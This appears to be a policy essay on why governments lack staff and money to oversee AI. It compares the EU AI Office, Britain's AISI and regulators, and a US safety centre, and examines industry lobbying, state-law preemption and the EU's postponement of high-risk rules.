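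Estimates of how many people the EU needs vary. The German MEP Axel Voss argued in December 2024 that the compliance and safety units alone should have at least 200. In September 2026 eight think tanks asked the Commission to expand the team from 36 people to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech article. That would require growth of about 45% a year for four years. Until then, AI Founders expects the office to act selectively and mostly on complaints. Complaints are a poor way to find dangerous capabilities in frontier models, because a customer who uses a model to write letters is unlikely to find out that it can also help design a pathogen.

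### Why AISI grew faster

AISI had about 250 staff within two years of its founding. It started with £100 million (about $135 million), two and a half times the AI Office's budget. The government let it pay more than typical civil service salaries. It tells applicants that it can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that the government had freed AISI from much of the usual bureaucracy so it could work like "great startups within government".

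One comparison between two bodies cannot separate these causes, but money is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A budget of €46.5 million was more than enough to pay a head of safety and a scientific adviser, yet the EU still had not filled those posts. The rules on pay, nationality and procedure probably mattered more for senior posts, which few people were qualified to fill. AISI also had the advantage of being in London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters and many researchers could join the government without moving.

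AISI is good evidence that a government can hire testers, but weaker evidence that it could hire the same people to enforce a law. Uuk pointed out to Transformer that many AISI staff may work only on advanced models and have no part in regulation. They run experiments and publish the results, which is close to what they would do at a company or university. An enforcement officer has to write to companies, keep records that will stand up in court and wait for lawyers. A researcher might accept a large pay cut to run experiments but not to do enforcement.

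Britain's success in hiring has come partly at the EU's expense. At least two people moved from the AI Office to AISI in 2025, though Friederike Grosse-Holz moved from AISI to the AI Office. When experts are this scarce, a better offer from one government can end up only moving them between public bodies.

### How fast the American centre lost ground

CAISSI's troubles in 2026 show how quickly oversight capacity can disappear. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since then. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. These details come from ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a reprint of an Associated Press investigation of 8 November.

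The most serious claim in the investigation concerns the centre's independence. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics feared that officials might change or suppress findings to please the industry, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Nobody has produced evidence that anyone altered a result, but outsiders cannot rule it out while the centre publishes nothing.

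The centre was never strong. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of AISI's, and the table's $80 million figure for AISI is calculated from that ratio. Ten people paid $1 million or more each would use up the centre's whole budget, leaving nothing for computing. Of the five parts of oversight capacity, it had some skilled staff, some access and some independence. Independence has proved the easiest to remove, because a government can end it with one instruction, while skill is lost gradually as people resign. Some staff have left the centre, but the number is unknown, and a new director might still find a competent team.

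CAISSI is therefore less an example of capacity being undone than of a small body that nobody had time to build up. Even so, it declined in about seven months, whereas AISI took two years to grow. Rebuilding could take longer still, because a researcher considering leaving a company for a government salary will notice that one of the last two directors lasted only days.

In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to protect the centre by putting it into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on the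 number of technical experts the centre could hire.

A statute would make the centre harder to abolish, but Congress would still have to approve its funding each year, and the bill alone would not keep a director in place. Even $100 million would be less than 2% of what US agencies awarded in AI grants and contracts in 2024. Members of both parties were willing to support the centre but settled on a fifth of what the sponsor thought it needed.

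### The regulators of ordinary products

Frontier testing institutes don't test most AI products. Banks, insurers, employers and phone companies answer to older regulators, which need people who understand AI in the fields they regulate.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 130 central banks and financial authorities, 350 financial companies and more than 140 AI vendors about AI between October 2025 and January 2026. The survey covered 151 countries, and the International Monetary Fund and other bodies helped with it. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, companies were adopting AI at more than twice the rate of their supervisors, and only two regulators in ten reported advanced use of it. Only 24% of the authorities collected data on how the industry was using AI, and another 43% had no plans to start within two years.

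A regulator can supervise banks' AI well without using much AI itself, so the gap in adoption is weak evidence of poor oversight. The lack of data is more serious, because a supervisor that does not know which banks use AI to decide on loans cannot choose which ones to inspect. The survey relies on the authorities' own answers, and those that replied may have been more interested in AI than those that did not. Financial regulators also tend to be better funded than other regulators, which are probably in a worse position. When the survey came out, Harish Natarajan of the World Bank said that authorities in emerging economies often lack both the data and the skills they need.

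The Cambridge researchers recommend that regulators adopt AI agents to keep up with the companies they oversee, which could help a small staff do more. But 69% of all respondents already relied on OpenAI, and the researchers warned that the financial system depends on too few suppliers. A regulator that followed their advice might depend on the same company as the banks it inspects.

Britain allows an unusually clear comparison of regulators in different parts of the economy. In February 2026 three of them answered questions about AI for the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026). Ofcom, which regulates communications, had about 100 technology experts and 60 specialists in AI and machine learning, more than the AI Office had in its safety unit. Its director for online safety technology, Andrew Breeze, said the pace of change was a challenge but Ofcom had the resources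 to meet it. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, said it could always do more with more money but was about to gain powers to demand technical reports and compel witnesses.

The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) was in a much weaker position. In 2012 the government set its budget at £17.1 million, then the minimum it needed to carry out its legal duties. The budget has not changed since, though the commission expected a small rise in the next financial year. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, described this as a 35% cut. If 35% is the fall in what the money will buy, the commission would need about £26 million a year to make up for it. The commission has also taken on extra work since 2012, such as checking companies' reports on the gender pay gap.

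The applicant in the earlier example, whom a hiring tool ranks too low because she is a woman, would naturally turn to the commission. It enforces the Equality Act, which covers employers and almost everybody who provides a service to the public. But its £17.1 million budget must cover all its work on equality and human rights, and a single case against a large software vendor could use up a noticeable part of that money.

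The government has known about the shortage since 2023, when it asked regulators to apply its five principles on AI. By June of that year, the EHRC had said it could not expand its work without government funding (UKTN, 2023). It also said it would need extra money to take on the principles (Local Government Lawyer, *Equalities watchdog expresses concern at its limited ability to respond*). Nearly three years later, Stephenson made the same complaint to Parliament.

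The way regulators are funded may explain much of the difference. Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office get most of their income from fees that companies and other organisations pay, while the EHRC depends on a government grant. When Ofcom takes on more work it can usually charge more, but the EHRC has to persuade the Treasury to increase its grant. Freezing that grant did as much damage as many deliberate cuts would have, without a minister having to announce a cut.

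### What the Joint Committee on Human Rights found

According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), which drew on over 70 written submissions and ten public hearings, British regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block those with unacceptable risks. The law applies mainly to whoever uses a system, such as an employer, and developers can often pass legal liability on to customers who know much less about the product.

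The committee's main proposal is a single independent regulator, set up by law, that could write codes of practice and punish companies that broke them. It could also take products off the market, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026). High-risk systems would need approval before anyone could sell or use them. Some uses would be illegal, including software that claims to read people's emotions, and so would developing very powerful AI that might escape human control.

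These proposals would require many more experts than the current system. When a regulator relies on complaints, hardly anyone notices a staff shortage, because cases that nobody investigates don't make the news. If products need approval, the same shortage creates a queue, and companies tell ministers how much each month of delay costs them. A government could then hire more people, which would leave Britain better off than it is now, or tell the regulator to approve products faster. A ban on AI that might escape control would be even harder to enforce, because the regulator would need staff who could recognise such a system while a company was still building it.

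At the February hearing, the regulators preferred a body that would coordinate their work to a new regulator, Computer Weekly reported, because AI has so many uses that specialists in each field are better placed to deal with it. Stephenson wanted the government to fund the existing regulators properly first. A new regulator would also recruit from the same small market as Ofcom, AISI and the Information Commissioner's Office, and in its first years it might mostly hire their staff. The committee responds that thirteen regulators with no coordinator leave gaps, and that people who fall into one have nobody to complain to.

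The government was due to reply by 14 November 2026. It had made no commitments by that date, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, so the proposals had no money or staff by early December.

### Ways to find the staff

Special pay scales have the best evidence behind them, since AISI used one and grew quickly. They don't have to match company salaries, because many researchers will take a pay cut to work on a problem they care about if the cut is small enough to live with. The main risk is that public bodies with special scales will draw staff from those without. If AISI can pay well and the EHRC cannot, someone who could have audited hiring software for the EHRC may test chatbots at AISI instead.

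Secondments, in which a company or university lends an employee to the government for a year or two, are quicker to arrange. Canada aims to bring 50 leaders from technology, finance, science and other fields into its public service this way, and Singapore also sends its officials into private companies. Von Knebel thinks good schemes can build expertise, but schemes that leave no knowledge behind may make a regulator more dependent on industry. An engineer on loan from one frontier AI developer should not test a rival's unreleased model, so it is safer to borrow people from universities or from industries such as cyber security.

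Regulators can also learn from companies through sandboxes, in which a company tries out a new product under supervision and with some rules relaxed. Britain's financial regulator pioneered them in 2016, and the Information Commissioner's Office has run its own for five years. Von Knebel puts the cost at six figures or more per programme and warns that participating companies may get preferential treatment. Sandboxes are also of limited use to a regulator without staff who can already follow what the company is doing.

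Fees from industry would suit frontier AI better than most fields, because there are few developers and they are rich. If the EU hired the 200 people Voss asked for, at a full cost of $250,000 each, it would spend $50 million a year. Split equally among the 27 companies that had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models by September 2025, that would be less than $2 million each, though charging according to turnover would be fairer. Such a fee would barely affect the largest companies and would protect the office from the kind of freeze that weakened the EHRC.

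A regulator funded by fees may come to see the companies that pay them as customers. Von Knebel notes that drug companies' payments to the US medicines regulator have coincided with faster approvals and more drugs being withdrawn after reaching the market. To reduce this risk, legislators could set a compulsory annual charge that applies whether or not the regulator approves a company's products, so that the regulator would lose no fee income by refusing one.

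Many of Britain's thirteen regulators with AI duties are too small to employ a full team. If all thirteen hired two specialists each, those 26 people would work mostly alone, with no senior colleague to learn from and little chance of promotion. A shared team of the same size could include experts in statistics, security and medicine, and lend them to whichever regulator had a case. Britain has made a start on this with the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which four regulators set up in 2020 and has created joint teams to study algorithms. The EHRC worked with the forum on a single project about fairness in AI. A shared team would need rules on whose cases come first, or the regulators with the most money would get most of its time.

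Expert panels are cheaper and can start work within weeks, but companies often dominate them. The EU's 52-member advisory group on AI ethics included only four ethicists. According to von Knebel, the group removed proposed limits on autonomous weapons and on surveillance because its industry members wanted a more positive text. Panels can also advise regulators on what to look for, but they don't carry out the inspections.

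Outside testers can do some of this work, and some of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues collected already allow it. A private testing firm can pay market salaries and hire people of any nationality, and the government needs far fewer staff of its own. But if the developer chooses and pays the tester, a strict tester will lose business. Official approval of testers can also go wrong. Von Knebel describes how the largest credit rating agencies persuaded the US financial regulator to make it hard for competitors to win official recognition. The small group that remained contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

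A regulator can reduce both risks by assigning the testers itself, paying them from a common fund and repeating some of their work. Suppose it reruns one test in ten, chosen at random, and a careless tester wrongly passes five products a year. The chance of catching at least one wrong pass in the first year is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Over three years and 15 wrong passes, it rises to 79%. A small team could do that much checking if its members could tell a bad test from a sound one and were allowed to publish their findings.

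## How much does industry lobbying explain?

Congress could have given CAISSI more than $10 million a year, and Britain could have raised the EHRC's grant. Industry lobbying may partly explain why rich governments leave overseers short of money. Companies spend heavily to shape AI policy, and in the United States they have helped to narrow or block some laws. But they disagree about what they want and have lost several large policy fights. Some governments also put promotion first without having much of an AI industry to please.

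### The theory of capture

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that every industry has reasons to use the state, which can hand out money, ban products and keep competitors out. He concluded that an industry usually obtains the regulation it wants, and that this regulation is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". This idea became known as regulatory capture, although Stigler's article never uses the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

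Stigler borrowed the idea that small groups organise more easily than large ones from the economist Mancur Olson (ProMarket, 2021). Suppose a rule on hiring software would cost ten vendors $2 million a year each and be worth $40 a year to each of a million job applicants. The rule would be worth twice its cost, but each vendor would gain by spending up to $2 million to stop it, while hardly any applicant would write a letter over $40.

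In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that when a policy benefits a few people and everybody shares the cost, the few usually get what they want with little opposition. He called this client politics, and a subsidy for AI developers fits it well. Oversight instead puts the cost on a few companies and spreads the benefits thinly. Wilson thought such rules could still pass if somebody stirred up the public, often after a scandal.

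Stigler's critics accept that this happens but doubt that it is the rule. An appraisal of his article in ProMarket lists five weaknesses, the first being that he overclaims. The economist Sam Peltzman offers a softer version of Stigler's argument, summarised on the blog Conversable Economist (2022), in which rules that make drugs or banks safer can still favour large companies because small ones find it harder to pay for compliance.

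Capture is also hard to prove. A minister who rejects a rule may have listened to a lobbyist or opposed the rule all along. Better evidence than the rejection alone would be a company's request followed by a decision that officials probably would not have made otherwise.

### Lobbying in Washington and Brussels

Lobbying firms in Washington took in almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Income in the last quarter was 38% higher than a year earlier. American lobbyists must list the subjects they work on but don't have to divide their fees among them, so some of this money probably paid for work on tax or trade.

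Fortune (2026) calculated that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. Anthropic and OpenAI had hardly any presence in Washington a few years ago, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), but their lobbying is growing fast. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.97 million on lobbying and OpenAI spent $1.2 million, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Their combined spending was more than CAISI's budget for three months, which is about $2.5 million.

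These totals do not show what the companies asked for. Anthropic's lobbyists worked on subjects including export controls, cyber security and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Some of that money may have gone towards stricter rules. Lobbying by OpenAI and Anthropic cannot explain why federal promotion began, because US agencies were already funding AI on a large scale in 2019, before either company had much of a presence in Washington. Microsoft and Google had been lobbying for much longer, so their influence is harder to rule out.

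In October 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate influence, added up companies' entries in the EU's lobbying register. Digital companies and their trade bodies declared spending about €151 million a year, up from €113 million in 2023. They also declared the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists, compared with 720 members of the European Parliament. The spending covers all digital policy, including competition and privacy, so it cannot be compared with the $130 million in Washington. Lobbying did not stop the EU from passing the AI Act, though companies later pressed it to postpone some of the rules.

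### Money in the 2026 midterm elections

A super PAC is an American campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on an election if it does not coordinate with the candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 midterms, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Most of the money came from two networks with different goals.

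Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national set of AI rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, co-founders of a venture capital firm, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on condition that none of it goes to elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million.

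By June the groups favouring regulation had spent more than their opponents, nearly $28 million against $22 million, according to Fortune. The pro-regulation side also had industry money, from a developer and its allies, whereas most accounts of regulatory capture assume an organised industry facing an unorganised public.

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act on AI safety and was running for Congress. In the Democratic primary, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. If Leading the Future aimed to keep a supporter of AI regulation out of that seat, its spending did not achieve that.

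What happened to Bores may still have frightened other legislators. The cryptocurrency industry created a network of super PACs called Fairshake, and Molly White, who tracks the technology industry's political spending, argues that much of its influence in Congress came from politicians' fear of it (*How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t*, 2026). If a legislator decides not to propose an AI bill because of what happened to Bores, the election results won't show it.

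That fear is probably weaker after November. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican in South Carolina, though White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counts nearly $4.1 million of AI money in that race. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". The same night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

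Win rates are a poor measure of this spending's effect. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. White calls this a "back the winners" strategy, which makes a network look powerful and rewards politicians who are friendly to it. Spending on safe seats may therefore be an attempt to gain goodwill with candidates who would have won anyway. Their votes over the next two years will show whether it worked.

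The published figures also omit some money. In April Leading the Future said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026)). White's Citation Needed tracker lists $80.8 million raised by the network's super PACs. The dates and definitions differ, but one affiliate, Build American AI, campaigns against stricter regulation and does not have to name its donors.

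### People who move between companies and government

Testing bodies hire engineers from AI companies for their skills, but political appointees decide what the rules should be. David Sacks was a venture capitalist before he became the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. A photograph published with Levy (2026), *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, shows him standing beside President Trump at the signing of the December 2025 order against state AI laws.

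*Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026) reports that some AI companies hired people with close ties to the Trump administration. Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft pledged money towards rebuilding the White House ballroom, one of Trump's priorities. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to Trump's political action committee.

It is difficult to say what these appointments changed. Before appointing Sacks, Trump had promised to repeal President Biden's AI order, so he may have chosen an adviser who already agreed with him. A few prominent examples also cannot show how common such appointments are. They show at most that people who had invested in technology companies, or had worked closely with them, were present when the administration decided its policy.

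### Who explains AI to legislators

Companies also influence policy by supplying information. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how lawmakers, knowing that they don't understand AI, look for people who do, many of whom work for the companies that a law would affect. Public pressure to act quickly can make this worse by leaving less time to find independent advice.

Stanford HAI counted five witnesses at congressional hearings on AI in 2017 and 102 in 2025. The table shows the breakdown of witnesses for each two-year Congress, except that the last row covers only 2025.

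| Congress | Industry | Academia | Government | Other, including nonprofits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–18 | 13% | 26% | 35% | 26% |
| 2019–20 | 19% | 35% | 17% | 30% |
| 2021–22 | 28% | 19% | 25% | 28% |
| 2023–24 | 27% | 25% | 15% | 33% |
| 2025 | 37% | 15% | 10% | 38% |

Industry's share of witnesses almost tripled. In 2025, about 38 witnesses were from companies, 15 were academics and 10 were officials. Stanford HAI calls industry the largest group, though the mixed "other" category was slightly larger.

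Party control alone does not explain the change in witnesses. Committee chairs choose most witnesses, but Republicans controlled both chambers in 2017–18 as well as in 2025. The early percentages are unreliable, though, because there were so few witnesses. Private companies also now make most frontier models, so committees have good reason to call them to learn how those models work.

The fall in government witnesses, from 35% to 10%, may matter more. A committee can compare a company's testimony with a regulator's only if a regulator with the relevant knowledge testifies. The government's difficulty in hiring AI experts therefore makes legislators more dependent on industry, even if no company does anything improper.

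Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), an early study of regulatory capture in American AI policy. The experts were mainly worried that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that gave too much weight to some goals. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems policymakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, such as lobbying, and ten mentioned influence over academics, for example through research funding. Nine mentioned companies' control of information.

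The interviews took place before the super PACs existed and before the fight over state laws became national. They recorded what experts believed, and many experts may have mentioned a channel only because it is easy to notice. No later study seems to have repeated them. Since the interviews, the witness counts have moved in the direction the experts feared, while campaign money, which is much more visible, has produced little.

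Older evidence suggests that businesses can influence rules by supplying arguments. Before a US agency adopts a rule, it usually has to publish a draft and invite comments. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Yackee and Yackee studied about 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001. They found that agencies changed the final rules to suit businesses that commented but did not appear to do so for other groups. None of those rules concerned AI, and businesses may have submitted better evidence. Even if they did, groups without staff to write technical comments are at a disadvantage.

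### The campaign to override state laws

The attempt to stop American states from regulating AI is the best test of the lobbying theory because both the companies' request and what followed are on record. State legislatures passed fewer than 10 AI-related laws in 2020 and 150 in 2025, by Stanford HAI's count. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to protect developers from state rules, and suggested that companies could voluntarily share their models with the federal government in return. Other companies and investors also wanted Congress to override, or preempt, state laws.

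Within months, Republicans in Congress made the first attempt, adding a ten-year ban on state AI regulation to a large spending bill. The ban would have overridden every state law aimed specifically at AI and, in the words of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, replaced them with "essentially nothing". Anthropic's chief executive publicly opposed it. On 1 July 2025 the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

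Supporters tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that Republican leaders dropped the measure, and cites a Forbes estimate that the lobbying contest over state laws was worth $150 million. One of the main groups defending the states, Americans for Responsible Innovation, gets money from donors concerned about AI safety. Wilson's theory allows for this, since wealthy donors can organise on behalf of a public that would not organise itself.

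In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. The order also tied some federal funding to states' cooperation. It exempted state laws on child safety, data centres and government purchasing. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the campaign against state AI laws still needed the courts or Congress.

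Colorado's AI Act was the only state law the order named, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The act covered software used for ranking job applicants, mortgages and student admissions. It required developers and users to disclose information about these systems and take steps to prevent discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) joined the case about two weeks later, arguing that laws like Colorado's force AI models to produce false results.

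The state's attorney general agreed not to enforce the act against xAI while the court considered the case, according to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, a note by the law firm Jenner & Block. By 9 May both chambers of the state legislature had passed a narrower replacement (AlgeriaTech (2026)). This is the campaign's clearest success, and it came within a month of xAI's lawsuit. But the legislature had already tried to narrow the act in 2025 and postponed its main deadlines when it could not agree on how, so the lawsuit probably sped up a retreat that was already under way.

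Six months after the order, Levy found other states still passing laws on children's use of chatbots, employers' use of AI and catastrophic risks. Many of the bills were narrower than earlier ones, which governors had blocked as too hard on the industry. In July xAI sued over a Minnesota law against software that creates fake nude images of real people, and the Justice Department supported the company (Constantin 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). In September the court refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI appealed.

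In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, who had supported the ten-year ban, and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would override state laws on developing AI models for only three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). These laws include a California law that makes companies publish summaries of their training data. In exchange, the draft proposed federal rules on catastrophic risks and cyber security. Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

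By September, three senators were negotiating a bill that would still override state laws but would also let the government block the release of unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Companies could challenge a decision in court. The senators had not agreed on how much power the government should have or who should run the safety tests, and they had not published the bill's text.

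In a little over a year, supporters of preemption had gone from offering nothing in return for it to discussing a power that no US agency has. That is a poor result for companies that wanted a single, light set of national rules, although Congress may yet pass something closer to it. Companies did better in the states. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS that covers the period to June 2026, finds that the toughest state bills on frontier AI failed, while modest ones that resembled companies' existing practice became law.

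That finding has two possible explanations, and both could be true. Companies may have lobbied to defeat the strong bills, or legislators may have copied the only working practices they could find. California's governor vetoed a strict frontier AI bill in 2024 after several large developers opposed it, then signed a milder one in 2025 with Anthropic's support. The lobbying was intense, but a panel of academics had also recommended the approach he adopted.

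### When companies ask for oversight

Some developers have asked for more oversight. Anthropic lobbies for safety standards, and OpenAI has sought more money for CAISSI. Chief executives of the leading laboratories also backed a slowdown in AI development in 2026.

Peltzman's point about large companies gives a reason to be suspicious of this. Suppose a rule costs every developer $5 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on compliance, and a start-up with $20 million would spend 25%. The large company might welcome the rule even if it did nothing for safety. It could risk even less by supporting CAISSI, which cannot order companies to do anything. A respected federal tester would also make it easier to argue that states should stay out of AI regulation.

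AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators to exempt them from antitrust law so that they could slow down together. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to protect the companies from competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The accusation is plausible, because an agreement to slow down could also protect whichever company was ahead when it was signed.

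Companies that lobby for AI rules may be sincere, but for policy their sincerity matters less than the details of the rules. Lawmakers can check whether a proposal binds the companies that support it and whether it spares small ones. The California law of 2025 applies only to developers of very large models, so it adds no compliance costs for small start-ups. An antitrust exemption that companies write for themselves and use without public oversight deserves much more suspicion.

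Groups other than AI companies could also capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the income of teachers, doctors, lawyers, media companies and many other well-organised groups. If these groups had the most influence over an AI regulator, it might keep useful products off the market. Capture theory therefore predicts that organised groups will win, but it does not by itself predict that governments will promote AI first.

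### Places with little AI industry

If lobbying were the main reason governments promote AI before building the capacity to oversee it, this should be most common where the AI industry is strongest. American states do not fit this pattern well. California, home to most of the leading developers, passed 62 AI-related laws from 2016 to 2025, more than twice as many as any other state. Montana has very little AI industry, but in 2025 it became the first state to create a "right to compute", which limits government restrictions on people's use of computing power. The number of laws doesn't measure how strict they are, and national campaigns can lobby in Montana too. Even so, California's voters and legislators were able to act against companies that employ many people there.

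Differences between countries fit the lobbying explanation no better. The United States has the largest industry and put promotion first, while the EU has few frontier developers and legislated early, as the explanation predicts. But China has a large industry and had binding rules early, while Japan and India have few frontier developers and chose voluntary guidance or a law without fines. Rwanda and Ghana planned to promote AI even though they had hardly any companies to lobby for it.

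Foreign companies may supply some of the missing pressure. OpenAI has signed agreements to build data centres with partners in countries including India, Norway and the United Arab Emirates, and Nvidia is working with Cassava Technologies on Africa's first "AI factory", a data centre built for AI. A government that wants such a project has a reason to avoid upsetting the company behind it. But Rwanda's oversight office would have stayed closed even without lobbying, because the government had hardly any money for its AI policy.

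Lobbying explains the content of American rules better than it explains why governments promote AI before they can oversee it. Companies helped to narrow state laws and are now bargaining over federal ones. They do not seem to be the reason CAISI is so small, since OpenAI wanted it to have more money. Britain fits the lobbying explanation better, because it built a testing institute that developers are willing to work with and has put off the law that would bind them. But a minister who fears losing access to the newest models might make the same choice without being lobbied.

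## How does missing capacity delay the rules?

On 24 July 2026 the EU published a law postponing its rules on high-risk AI systems, nine days before many of the rules were due to start. Companies had lobbied for more time, but the reason the legislators gave in the law's preamble was that the technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would check whether companies complied.

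A shortage of oversight capacity can prolong itself. A parliament sets duties that start on a fixed date. When the date approaches and nobody has finished the standards or staffed the authority, companies can fairly say they don't know what to do or whom to ask, so legislators postpone it. The officials trying to build the authority then lose their best argument for money, that the rules were about to start.

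Suppose a ministry planned to hire ten inspectors at €80,000 a year each, and legislators then postponed the rules by 16 months. Paying the inspectors during the delay would cost about €1.07 million, and the finance ministry would ask why they couldn't join later. If hiring takes nine months, the ministry can wait seven months and still be ready on the new date. But it would then have no more spare time than before the delay, and one failed recruitment round or a change of government would give legislators a reason to postpone again.

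A delay can also give a late but willing government the time it needs. The EU's experience contains evidence for both possibilities.

### Late authorities and late standards

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, a year before the first high-risk duties were to start. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) checked their progress using official websites, draft laws and press reports. One week before the deadline, 21 of the 27 had not submitted an implementing law, and 13 had not announced their authorities. Most published plans relied on existing bodies, which means that few states were late because they were creating new ones.

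By March 2026, the European Commission's public list named a single contact point for only eight states, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026). A single contact point represents a country's AI authorities to Brussels and the public. The list is a rough guide, because a version from about the same time, on the Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* page, marked three of the eight as awaiting a final national decision and left out Denmark and Finland. Those two and Italy were the only countries with a national AI law among the 19 that Cullen International (2026) surveyed in April.

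The Future of Life Institute checked each country separately and found in June 2026 that nine states had named both types of authority, 12 had got part of the way and six had named neither. *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, says instead that the states complied. Its total probably includes the many bodies that already inspect products such as lifts and toys. These bodies will have a role when those products contain AI, but an inspector of lifts is not ready to check hiring software.

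By June 2026 all 27 EU states had listed the public bodies that protect fundamental rights, which the AI Act also required. Listing an existing equality commission requires no new spending, whereas naming an enforcer commits a government to giving it adequate staff and money.

The standards were late too. The Commission requested them in 2023, but companies still had none for the duties on high-risk AI systems in November 2025. The AI Act describes these duties in general terms, for example on the quality of training data and on human oversight. Harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request, turn the duties into procedures. For hiring software, a standard might specify which groups of applicants to compare and how many test cases to run. Regulators presume that a company that follows the standard complies with the law.

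### What the Digital Omnibus on AI changed

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under the proposal, the high-risk rules would start after the Commission confirmed that standards or other help were available. Rules for sensitive uses such as hiring would start six months after that decision, and rules for AI in regulated products 12 months after it. If the decision never came, the rules would start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

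The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments, dropped the flexible start and made the two outer limits the fixed dates. Their version, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026).

| Requirement | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
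|---|---|---|
| States name their AI authorities | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Each state has a sandbox for testing AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

The legislators did not extend the missed August 2025 deadline, so a state without an authority was a year overdue. But it had no high-risk rules to enforce for another 16 months, and it got an extra year to open a sandbox, which is part of oversight capacity.

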